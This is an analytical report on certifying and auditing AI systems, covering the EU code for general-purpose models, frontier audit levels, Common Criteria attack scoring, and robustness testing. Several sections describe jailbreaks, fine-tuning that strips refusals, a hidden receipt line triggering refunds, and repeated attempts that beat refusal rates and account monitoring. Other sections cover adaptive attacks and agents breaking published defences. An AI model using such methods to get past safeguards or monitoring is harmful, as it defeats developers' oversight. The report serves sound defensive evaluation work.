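No comparable certificate exists for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers make commitments and, increasingly, promise to give auditors access. The main set of commitments in the EU is the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the code to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for such models until a harmonised standard exists.

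The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chapter requires developers to consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. One of its ten commitments covers safety mitigations and another covers security mitigations.

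Safety mitigations reduce the harm a model's behaviour could cause. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or give a few trusted users access first. These measures have to withstand deliberate attacks. The code mentions jailbreaking, or wording a request so that a model gives an answer it was trained to refuse, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to remove its refusals.

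Security mitigations protect a model from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training, are the main target for theft because anyone who has them can run the model on other computers. The mitigations are ordinary information security measures, such as access controls, encryption and checks on employees. A developer need not apply them to a model that is less capable than one already free to download, presumably because stealing it would give a thief nothing new.

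Safety and security failures can both involve an attacker, so the line between the two commitments depends on what the attacker does to the model. If a terrorist persuades a model to explain how to make a pathogen, that is a safety failure, whereas copying the weights from the developer's servers is a security failure.

The code is more specific about potential thieves, because each signatory must define a security goal that states which attackers its measures should stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state and the company's own insiders. EASA's three security objectives include no comparable threat model. The safety commitment has no goal of this kind, but an appendix on evaluations partly makes up for this by requiring testers to try at least as hard to draw dangerous answers out of a model as realistic misusers would. The developer still judges which misusers are realistic.

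The code also provides for independent outside evaluators, unless the developer's model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is practical in a field with few experts, but it gives a developer less reason to search hard.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier audits

Outside evaluators can range from a contractor with a week's access to the public product to a team that reads internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale to distinguish them. It defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information.

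| AI Assurance Level | What the audit provides | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with considerable reliance on what the company provides | Baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |
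| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |

An AAL describes how far a reader can trust the auditor's conclusions, whereas an assurance level in aviation depends on how severe a failure would be. The AAL alone doesn't show how safe a model is, because a dangerous model could have an AAL-1 audit and a harmless one an AAL-2 audit.

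In the earlier schemes, the assessor may suspect that an applicant chose a flattering metric but mostly accepts that the documents are genuine. At AAL-4, the highest level, the auditor treats the applicant as a possible adversary who might hide a model, falsify a log or prepare a special version for the test. Ruling out such deception is far harder than reading documents, and nobody can do it yet.

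Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before the company sells it, for example when staff use it internally. A product certificate issued at the time of sale would come too late to address such harm. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each report to list the conditions under which it remains valid and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. If conclusions can become misleading that quickly, AIUC-1's quarterly tests are too infrequent on their own.

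Some of the paper's other recommendations also conflict with the way AIUC-1 works. It calls for rules that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for urgent work on forms of payment that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. It also proposes a non-profit body, with government-approved standards, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Two of the paper's many authors work at AIUC, and the paper recommends that governments require frontier developers bidding for public contracts to have explicit insurance for AI risks. The paper states that authors do not necessarily endorse all of it, so neither fact is strong evidence of AIUC's own position.

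TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a white paper written with TÜV AI.Lab, calls for independent checks of frontier AI, more testing expertise and a binding international safety framework. The association's members sell inspections and would be obvious candidates to carry out the checks, so they have an interest in the proposal. It still has merit, since Brundage and colleagues also see a shortage of qualified auditors as one of the most urgent problems.

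### The White House accord

In the United States, voluntary outside audits of the largest developers are about to begin. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against.

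That order is not necessarily a mistake, because an auditor can spend the first weeks finding out what controls exist. But it lets the companies choose their auditors before anyone knows how demanding the work will be. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, which worries Zeltser in the case of AIUC-1. The value of the audits will depend on how much access the auditors get. An auditor who sees only what the company provides cannot reach the higher levels of the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, even if the report looks thorough.

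### When the attacker belongs under safety

In the frontier documents, "safety" has a broader meaning than in machinery inspection. It still concerns harm to people, but developers of language models also use it to cover harm that someone intends, such as when a user seeks help with a weapon.

Unlike the vandal who paints a truck to make the camera fail, a user who asks a language model for instructions to make a pathogen wants the model to work well. A more capable model gives that user a more useful answer, so improving reliability in the ordinary sense can make this safety problem worse.

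The three frameworks sort the same events differently:

| Event | EU code | Brundage and colleagues | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user talks a model into explaining how to make a pathogen | Safety mitigations | Intentional misuse | Society; attack tests under security |
| Someone steals the model's weights | Security mitigations | Information security | Security |
| A model gives a patient false medical information | Usually outside the systemic risks | Unintended behaviour | Reliability, or safety as high-risk advice |
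| A hidden line in a receipt triggers a refund | Usually outside the systemic risks | No exact category; closest to misuse or information security | Security; the payment also under reliability |

AIUC-1 uses "safety" mostly for bad output and puts misuse under "society". Brundage and colleagues give misuse its own category. This is the clearest of the three approaches because a reader can see at once whether an audit covered the use of the model to attack others.

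Classifying a risk under security instead of safety changes what counts as evidence, because safety figures are often averages. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests. If 1,000 people each ask once, about one gets an answer. If one person makes 1,000 different attempts, each with the same 0.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one answer is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Attackers also learn from each refusal, and attack tests have found current defences weak against people who keep trying.

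Monitoring can reduce the chance that repeated attempts succeed more than a better refusal rate does. If the developer blocks an account after ten suspicious requests, a person who keeps trying has only about a 1% chance of getting an answer before the block, though opening new accounts would raise it. An assessor should therefore check how quickly the developer notices repeated attempts, as well as how often the model refuses. Neither figure applies to a stolen copy of the model, because the thief can switch off the monitoring, try as often as the hardware allows, and retrain the model until it no longer refuses.

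## Common Criteria: certification that rates the attacker's effort

Blocking an account after ten suspicious requests increases the effort needed to attack a language model, but does not make an attack impossible. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products (ISO/IEC 15408), provide a way to score that effort. Governments in Europe and North America developed them in the 1990s, and laboratories have used them mostly for products such as smart cards, chips, firewalls and operating systems. EASA's security objectives do not specify how strong an attacker a product must withstand. Under the Common Criteria, the applicant must specify this strength, and a laboratory then looks for attacks that require less.

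### The security target and the evaluation levels

The applicant, usually the product's maker, writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats to it, the assumptions about its surroundings and the requirements it must meet. For a door with a keypad, one threat might be a stranger who guesses the code, and one assumption might be that nobody films the keys. A protection profile is a ready-made set of threats and requirements for one type of product, such as passport chips. It stops competing makers from each writing an easier security target, but a maker can also write a security target without a profile.

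atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) sets out the two points an evaluation has to settle. Controls are sufficient if they would counter the threats by doing what the maker claims, and correct if they really do it. A keypad that works exactly as designed but accepts two-digit codes is correct and insufficient.

Applicants usually choose one of seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) lists among the 2022 edition's predefined packages. At higher levels, the evaluator examines more design documents and tests more thoroughly, but the product does not necessarily have more protection. Each level includes a grade of vulnerability analysis, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, in which the evaluator looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. The strengths and scores below come from the evaluators' handbook, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for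 Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

| Grade | Normally part of | Attacker the product must withstand | Minimum score of any attack that works | How the evaluator searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAN.1 | EAL1 | Basic | 10 | Public sources |
| VAN.2 | EAL2, EAL3 | Basic | 10 | Also an analysis without a fixed plan |
| VAN.3 | EAL4 | Enhanced-basic | 14 | Focuses on areas of concern |
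| VAN.4 | EAL5 | Moderate | 20 | Works through all design evidence by a set method |
| VAN.5 | EAL6, EAL7 | High | 25 | As for VAN.4 |

The handbook calls for a search of conference papers and university theses only from VAN.3 upwards. This is reasonable for a firewall, because practical weaknesses soon appear in security bulletins. But it is a serious gap for a learned model, since researchers publish many of the attacks in those papers. An evaluator at VAN.2 could follow the handbook and never read about a well-known way to fool the model.

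### How the score works

The evaluator adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find, develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
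| Window of opportunity (access to the product) | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several kinds made to order 9 |

The factors can substitute for one another, since an expert may need a week for an attack that would take a layman months. The evaluator has to use the combination that requires the least effort. An attack does not count if no window of opportunity is long enough to carry it out. Some of the handbook's examples are out of date. It classes hundreds of linked PCs as specialised equipment, but anyone with a credit card can now rent that much computing power.

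The handbook works through the example of a terminal protected by a pass number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 4567 are forbidden. The evaluator assumes the worst case, a user who picks four digits. That leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 possible numbers, and an attacker must try about half of them, or 2,513, on average. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong entry, but the count resets after five minutes. A patient attacker can therefore make five attempts every five minutes, or 60 an hour, and gets in after about 42 hours.

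The first column below is the official example, and the other two extend it to a system that requires six digits. Such a system has 151,190 possible numbers, and guessing takes about 52 days.

| Factor | Four digits | Six digits | Six digits, supervised terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
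| Total | 1 | 7 | 17 |
| Highest grade the product can pass | None | None | VAN.3 |

The official text describes the access as "easy", which would add a point. It also places a total of 1 below Basic, although its table starts Basic at 0. Neither mistake changes the result, because the four-digit system fails at every grade.

Supervision adds more to the score here than the two extra digits do. An applicant could raise the score by writing "staff supervise the terminals" into the security target's assumptions, and a buyer whose terminals stand in an empty corridor would get much less protection than the certificate indicates. The total also depends on which attacks the evaluator thinks of. The lock applies to each terminal separately, so an attacker who uses ten terminals at once needs only about five days. Time then scores 1 and access 4, and the total drops from 17 to 5.

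Common Criteria evaluators give no points for an attacker's motivation when they rate the effort an attack takes. The standard's handbook explains that, except at the extremes, nobody can derive the probability of an attack from motivation. Evaluators therefore do not have to guess how often attacks will happen, whereas the Fraunhofer catalogue requires that guess.

The handbook describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows other values for other technologies. ENISA publishes a separate guide for one family of products, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), from GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure chips, compares the general table with the smart-card table, which scores finding an attack and repeating it separately. Separate scores matter for connected products because an attack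 that took one team months to find may then work on every device. GlobalPlatform calls such scaling "catastrophic" and lists the evaluation of software-only products as an open problem.

### The European version and Article 51

The EU's version of the scheme, the EUCC, has applied since February 2025. It is based on the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which allows three assurance levels (basic, substantial and high), but the EUCC offers only the upper two. "Substantial" corresponds to VAN.1 or VAN.2, and "high" to VAN.3, VAN.4 or VAN.5. Two products with a "high" certificate can therefore differ widely in resistance, since one may be broken by an attack rated at 14 points and the other only by one rated at 25. EU rules call for analysis comparable to VAN.5 for the hardware that protects the keys in digital identity wallets.

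The EUCC does not permit self-assessment, according to the recitals reproduced by Europalov. The applicant chooses the level but, according to another of the European Commission's recitals, should document the intended use and its risks so that the assessor can judge whether that level is suitable. This gives the assessor grounds to object if the maker of a driverless machine asks for VAN.1.

Article 51 of the Cybersecurity Act sets ten general security objectives for European schemes, to the extent that they apply:

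1. Protect data against accidental or unauthorised access and disclosure.
2. Protect data against accidental or unauthorised loss, alteration and unavailability.
3. Limit people, programs and machines to what their access rights allow.
4. Identify and document known dependencies and vulnerabilities.
5. Record who used which data, services or functions, and when.
6. Make it possible to check those records.
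7. Verify that products contain no known vulnerabilities.
8. Restore service promptly after an incident.
9. Make products secure by default and by design.
10. Supply up-to-date software and hardware, with secure updates.

The first two objectives cover accidents as well as attacks, so security and reliability overlap even here. Most of the ten concern data, access and maintenance. Like the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, they fit tampering with stored training data better than a painted truck. For the truck, an assessor would have to rely on the objectives about known vulnerabilities and secure design, which are broad enough to cover it but do not specify how often a detector may be wrong.

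The Commission proposed a replacement for the Act on 20 January 2026. According to JD Supra's *EU Commission Proposes Revised Cybersecurity Act to Bolster EU Cyber Resilience*, certification would stay voluntary for businesses, and an organisation could also certify its overall cybersecurity posture. DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) adds that ENISA would do more work on technical specifications for schemes. The proposal went to the European Parliament and the Council. DLA Piper forecast in February that they would adopt it in late 2026 or, more likely, in 2027. The 2019 Act applies until a new one replaces it. A certificate for an organisation's posture could show a buyer that the camera company guards its training data, but it would not show how much work it takes to fool the camera.

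### What would the laboratory evaluate?

At least one Common Criteria certificate covers adversarial inputs. In April 2022, the Dutch scheme certified version 1.2 of MindSpore, Huawei's open-source software for building and running neural networks. The standard had no suitable requirements, so Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022) defines a new class of requirements for artificial intelligence. The threat it addresses is an adversarial image that looks unaltered to a person. The software has to generate such images and help developers train models that withstand them.

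For the generator, Huawei specifies 11 attack methods and a pass mark for each test. These are four of the tests:

| Attack | Network and images | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Pass mark: accuracy must fall below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | LeNet5, handwritten digits | 0.987 | 0.377 | 0.501 |
| Fast gradient sign | ResNet50, small photos | 0.949 | 0.160 | 0.328 |
| Carlini–Wagner | ResNet50, small photos | 0.949 | 0.644 | 0.715 |
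| Projected gradient descent | ResNet50, small photos | 0.949 | 0.000 | 0.200 |

Huawei calculated each pass mark from its own result *x*, as *x* + 0.2 × (1 − *x*), so the generator passes if it performs nearly as well for the evaluator as it did for Huawei. This is a fair test of whether the software is correct, in atsec's sense, but it does not test whether the attacks are strong enough, because the formula would have given a weaker generator an easier pass mark.

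According to *Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022), SGS Brightsight, a laboratory in Delft, repeated all of Huawei's tests and tried the generated images on other models. It then used adversarial images from other software to attack models that MindSpore had hardened, and found no exploitable vulnerability. The testing took six weeks of effort. The certificate is at EAL2, plus procedures for reporting flaws, so the laboratory looked only for vulnerabilities that an attacker with Basic attack potential could exploit.

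The MindSpore project announced the result as the "World's First Trustworthy AI Framework Certified with CC EAL2+". Huawei states in the security target that the evaluation does not focus on individual models, and assumes that the developer uses trustworthy training data. The certificate therefore excludes data poisoning. It also doesn't show that a camera built with MindSpore is hard to fool, although a customer could easily conclude this from the announcement. A camera maker would need a separate evaluation of the finished detector.

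A protection profile for AI could set a common scope. *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026), presented at the International Common Criteria Conference on 1 October 2026, proposes a modular profile for machine-learning systems in general. It would replace evaluations that concentrate on exploiting the model with ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing, aimed at the AI-specific assets in the draft European cybersecurity standard prEN 18282. Existing laboratories could start on this quickly, because evaluating how weights and training data are protected resembles work they already do. But an evaluation that doesn't include attacks on the model wouldn't test for cases like the painted truck.

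ENISA has studied the question since at least 2023. *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (Pascu, 2024) describes one of its cases, in which a clinic rents a cloud platform, trains a model to detect osteoporosis in X-rays and sells the tool to other clinics. The platform might qualify for a certificate under a planned EU scheme for cloud services, but the certificate would not cover the clinic's model. *AI and Cybersecurity* (Pascu, 2025) lists what certification would need before it could cover AI systems, including new requirements and protection profiles for the EUCC, and evaluation standards specific to machine learning. The slides describe the work as "a feasibility study, not a full-fledged AI cybersecurity scheme" and give early 2025 as the date for the full report.

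### When an error counts as a vulnerability

The pass-number terminal has failed if it lets in one stranger. The building-site camera misses about 15 in every 100 excavators even when no one is attacking it, so a single missed excavator does not prove that it has a vulnerability. The camera's security target therefore needs a different criterion for what counts as a vulnerability.

One workable way to separate vulnerabilities from ordinary errors is by the attacker's control over the result. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) distinguishes attacks that cause any wrong label from attacks that cause the one the attacker wants. For the camera, a vulnerability could be any method that lets an attacker choose a vehicle and make the detector miss it in, say, nine of ten approaches. The evaluator could then score each method by effort, and ordinary misses would remain a reliability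 problem. Another possibility is to test against the system's purpose. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues for looking beyond compromised resources, such as a stolen password, to violated behavioural objectives. The objective might be that the machine never drives within five metres of a vehicle, and hiding a truck from the camera with paint would not count as a violation if the radar still detected it.

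The painted pattern then gets a score like any other attack. Suppose an expert (6 points) needs two months (7) to design it from public information (0) with standard equipment (0), and needs the truck for an afternoon (1). The total is 14, just enough for the camera to pass VAN.3. Once the pattern is public, as with the stop-sign sticker, the total drops to 1. With the general table, evaluators see this weakness only after the pattern is published. The smart-card approach would reveal it from the start, because it scores repeating the attack separately.

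An evaluator should also compare the pattern with cruder methods. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* points out that a reasonable attacker will probably prefer an easier attack that doesn't target the model. A high score for the painted pattern provides little assurance if covering the lens with mud has the same effect.

### What happens after retraining

Brown and colleagues state that the MindSpore result applies only to the version the laboratory evaluated. For ordinary software, the Common Criteria relax this rule through assurance continuity, which can extend a certificate to a new version if the changes do not affect security. The maker can show which lines of code changed, and an assessor can see that a change such as a new menu font is harmless.

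Retraining produces no such list. Training on a thousand new images can change every weight in the detector, and nobody can tell by reading the weights whether an attack once rated at 14 points would now be rated at 8. The cautious approach is to treat each retrained model as a new product. Huawei avoids the problem by assuming that developers do not retrain a model while it is in use. That assumption suits a camera with two releases a year but rules out a system that keeps learning. Pascu lists retraining and continuous learning among the challenges for certification.

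A scheme could instead let the maker rerun an agreed set of attacks after each retraining and call in the laboratory only if the results get worse. This would be affordable, but the maker could train the model to withstand only the agreed attacks. The laboratory would therefore need to keep some attacks secret and change them regularly.

### Old versions, slow evaluations and paying customers

Critics of the Common Criteria object that a certificate covers only one version of a product, under assumptions that few buyers read. Defenders reply that every test is limited to what was tested, and that the security target at least makes the assumptions public. This is a good answer for a government department with its own security staff, but it is little help to a building contractor. A protection profile with realistic assumptions would help the contractor more.

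Slow certification is harder to defend for AI. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) has a change history that runs from July 2022 to February 2024, though some of that delay may be Huawei's own. The certificate for version 1.2 is valid until April 2027, according to sec-certs. Attack methods can change a great deal in five years, and Brown and colleagues leave it to the customer to decide when the product needs another assessment. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a faster European standard, in which the work for each task is planned in advance and penetration tests are still included. A fixed evaluation time would suit frequently retrained models, as long as the certificate states how short it was.

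The applicant also usually chooses and pays the laboratory. Huawei was both developer and sponsor of the MindSpore evaluation, and Dutch laboratories are commercial firms. A maker who finds a laboratory too strict can take the next product elsewhere. Suppose leniency brings a laboratory €300,000 in repeat business and its licence is worth €10 million. With these invented figures, leniency is profitable unless it carries more than a 3% risk of losing the licence. Honest evaluation therefore depends on how often someone catches weak evaluations.

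The scheme addresses this by supervising the laboratories. In the Netherlands, TÜV Rheinland Nederland licenses them, oversees their evaluations and issues the certificates, in cooperation with the Ministry of the Interior. The laboratories also need accreditation. This is a stronger check than in AIUC-1, where the company behind the standard accredits the auditors itself.

Supervision is likely to work less well for learned models. Few people are surprised when researchers fool a certified image classifier, so the laboratory is under less pressure to explain itself than when they break a certified smart card. It can also reply that the attack was beyond the certified level, and outsiders cannot check this because the technical report of the evaluation is confidential. If the laboratory published the score and success rate of every attack it tried, without the instructions for carrying them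 out, outsiders could judge whether it had missed an easy attack.

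## Attack tests on machine-learning models

A buyer would have to interpret attack success rates differently from ordinary test results, even if a laboratory published the rate for every attack it tried. A reliability test estimates how often a model errs on inputs not chosen to fool it, while an attack test searches for inputs that do. The two kinds of error have different formulas, and a model can do very well on one test and fail almost completely on the other.

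### Average error and worst-case error

Let *f* be the model, *x* an input and *y* the correct answer. For inputs drawn at random from the conditions of use:

average error = P[ *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* ]

Now let *S* be the set of changes an attacker may make, for example any change of up to two brightness levels per pixel:

worst-case error = P[ *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y* for at least one change *δ* in *S* ]

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks, uses robust accuracy, the complement of the second quantity. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and keeps classifying the same way under every allowed change.

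Random sampling is enough to estimate the average error. To estimate the worst-case error, a tester can still sample the inputs but has to search for the change to each input that causes the largest error. An invented example shows how much this matters. A detector decides whether greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, contain a vehicle. In pictures with a vehicle, the pixels in the positions of a chessboard's white squares have an average brightness of 129, and those in the positions of the black squares average 127. In pictures without a vehicle, the two averages are swapped. Each pixel also has random noise with a standard deviation of 32 levels, which hides the pattern from the eye.

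The detector subtracts 128 from each pixel's value, reverses the sign for black squares, averages all 10,000 results and reports a vehicle if the average is above zero. Averaging divides the noise by 100, to 0.32. A picture with a vehicle scores +1 on average, about 3.1 standard deviations above zero, so the detector is right 99.9% of the time.

| Change to the picture | Effect on the average score | Vehicles missed |
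|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1% |
| Each pixel randomly 2 levels brighter or darker | About ±0.02 | 0.1% |
| Whole picture 2 levels darker, as under a cloud | 0 | 0.1% |
| White squares 2 levels darker, black squares 2 levels brighter | −2 | 99.9% |

The last change is no larger than the others and just as hard to see, but all 10,000 of its small steps push the score in the same direction. A tester trying random patterns would have one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of finding it, whereas an attacker who knows the detector can work it out at once. Brau and colleagues observe the same in real networks, where harmful changes take fairly little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large.

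A longer reliability test would narrow the estimate of the average error, but the worst-case error could still be anything up to 100%.

### An upper bound and a lower bound

A certifier could accept two kinds of evidence about the worst case, an attack test or a mathematical proof. They approach the true value from opposite sides:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, but a failed attack does not prove that it is, because a different attack might succeed. If a model still classifies 62% of the test images correctly under attack, its robust accuracy on those images is at most 62%, and a better attack might reduce the measured accuracy to zero.

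Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change in the set *S* would cause a misclassification. It may understate the model's robustness, because a model can withstand changes even when no known method can prove that it does. The proof does not cover changes outside *S*, so its value depends on whether real attackers use only changes in *S*.

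Exact proof methods decide every case and give a counterexample whenever the model can be fooled. This problem is NP-complete for common types of network, so computing time can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. Most researchers therefore use faster methods that prove less. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading methods for changes measured by straight-line distance.

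ISO/IEC 24029, the international series on the robustness of neural networks, gives certifiers limited help in choosing attack tests. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, provides background. Tambon and colleagues list it among documents that give an overview without detailed specifications or risk levels. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which aim to prove robustness.

### Randomised smoothing in numbers

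Randomised smoothing turns almost any classifier into one that comes with a guarantee:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value.
2. Let the model classify each copy, and take the most frequent answer as the result.
3. From the votes, calculate *pA*, a cautious low estimate of the probability of the winning answer, and *pB*, a cautious high estimate for the runner-up.
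4. Calculate the radius within which no change to the image can alter the result.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formula for the best-performing version:

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.99 and *pB* = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(*pA*) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(*pB*) is −2.33, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

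Sampling fails against an attacker elsewhere, but it works here because the tester generates the noise and can make the copies independent. If 300 copies all get the same answer, the rule of three puts *pA* at 0.99 or more with 95% confidence. More copies add little, since 100,000 unanimous copies raise *pA* to 0.99997 but the radius only to about 2.0. The copies must also be run each time the model is used, because the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original model. With 300 copies per picture, a camera that takes ten pictures a second would have to run its model 3,000 times a second.

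The radius is a distance: square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the root. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them. Some examples show how far 1.16 goes:

| Change | Distance | Within 1.16? |
|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by half a brightness level out of 255 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Every value changes by one level | 1.52 | No |
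| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.73 | No |
| A slight rotation changes 1% of the values by 0.5 | 19 | No |
| A sticker covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each value by 0.5 | 43 | No |
| Someone rewords a prompt | No pixel distance exists | No |

The guarantee therefore protects well against an attacker who makes invisible changes to a digital file, but hardly at all against one who paints on a physical object. Researchers have built certificates for rotations and some other changes, though each type of change needs its own proof.

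A certificate also establishes only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that gives the same answer to every image with a probability of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, it would receive a certified radius of about 0.34 for every image, even though it is useless. An image that someone has already altered can also receive a certificate. If a painted truck fools the building-site camera, the camera may certify "no vehicle", which guarantees that small changes to the picture will not correct the error. This does no harm in a laboratory, because the testers know the right answers and count only the correct ones. Nobody supplies the right answer on a building site, so the machine should not treat a certificate as evidence that the picture can be trusted.

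A Lipschitz network needs to run only once, because its designers limit how fast its scores can change as the input changes. If *L* is that limit, the radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by *L*√2. With *L* = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is 0.5 ÷ 1.41, or about 0.35. The limit has to be built in during design and training, so a manufacturer cannot just add it to an off-the-shelf detector. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with certificates of comparable size.

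### When the attacker knows the defence

The record of attack tests is discouraging, mostly because inventors are usually the first to test their own defences. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises the early history. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting altered images. A later team found that seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference only made attacks harder to compute, and it got round all seven. Another team chose thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 and broke them all.

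These failures have continued. In 2024, a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" looked promising because it was highly accurate and appeared highly robust while needing little computation. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, using 100 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes respectively. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

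| Test | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Best result of the adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

An assessor who relied on the standard suite would have overestimated the defence's robustness on CIFAR-10 almost sixfold. The adaptive attacks used only known techniques, but applying them took persistence.

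Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack itself. They modified the model so that every input was certain to have a weakness nearby, then ran the original attack on the modified model. The attack passed only 60% of these checks, so its failure to break the real defence was weak evidence that the defence was robust. A certification scheme could require laboratories to run this check and report the pass rate alongside their results, much as medical laboratories test samples with a known answer.

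Attackers also make mistakes. The first version of the retest allowed changes ten times larger than the rules permitted, and one of the defence's authors found the bug. The corrected version saves the altered images and uses a separate program to check them against the original defence. Such errors are a good reason to let applicants examine the images that defeated their product.

More recent tests also show that defences work less well against attackers who know about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tests ways of cleaning the images that AI agents see on web-shop pages. On 60 pages, accuracy with image compression was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. With added noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), attacks designed for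 the best-known defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, have also defeated it. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which tests with AutoAttack overestimated how robust such defences were.

Adversarial training, a defence that trains the model on altered images, has held up against attacks for years, though *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* points out that its protection does not carry over from one type of alteration to another. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that testing defences resembles ordinary computer security, where human attackers often do better than automated ones.

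AI is also making adaptive attacks easier. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the paper and code for 51 published implementations of image defences and asked the agents to break them. In the first version of the study, the best agent broke 21%. In the final version, several agents together broke 37% of the published implementations and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published implementations, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. Both models are now well behind the state of the art, so today's share is probably higher. An evaluator who gives points for expertise when scoring attack potential should check whether an agent can now supply that expertise.

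### How robust are current image models?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image models with AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks, because it aims to show the best known figure for each model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 defended models, published up to 2024, with undefended ones. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. The last column compares each model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design.

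| Images and allowed change | Models | Mean accuracy, no attack | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean accuracy lost through the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
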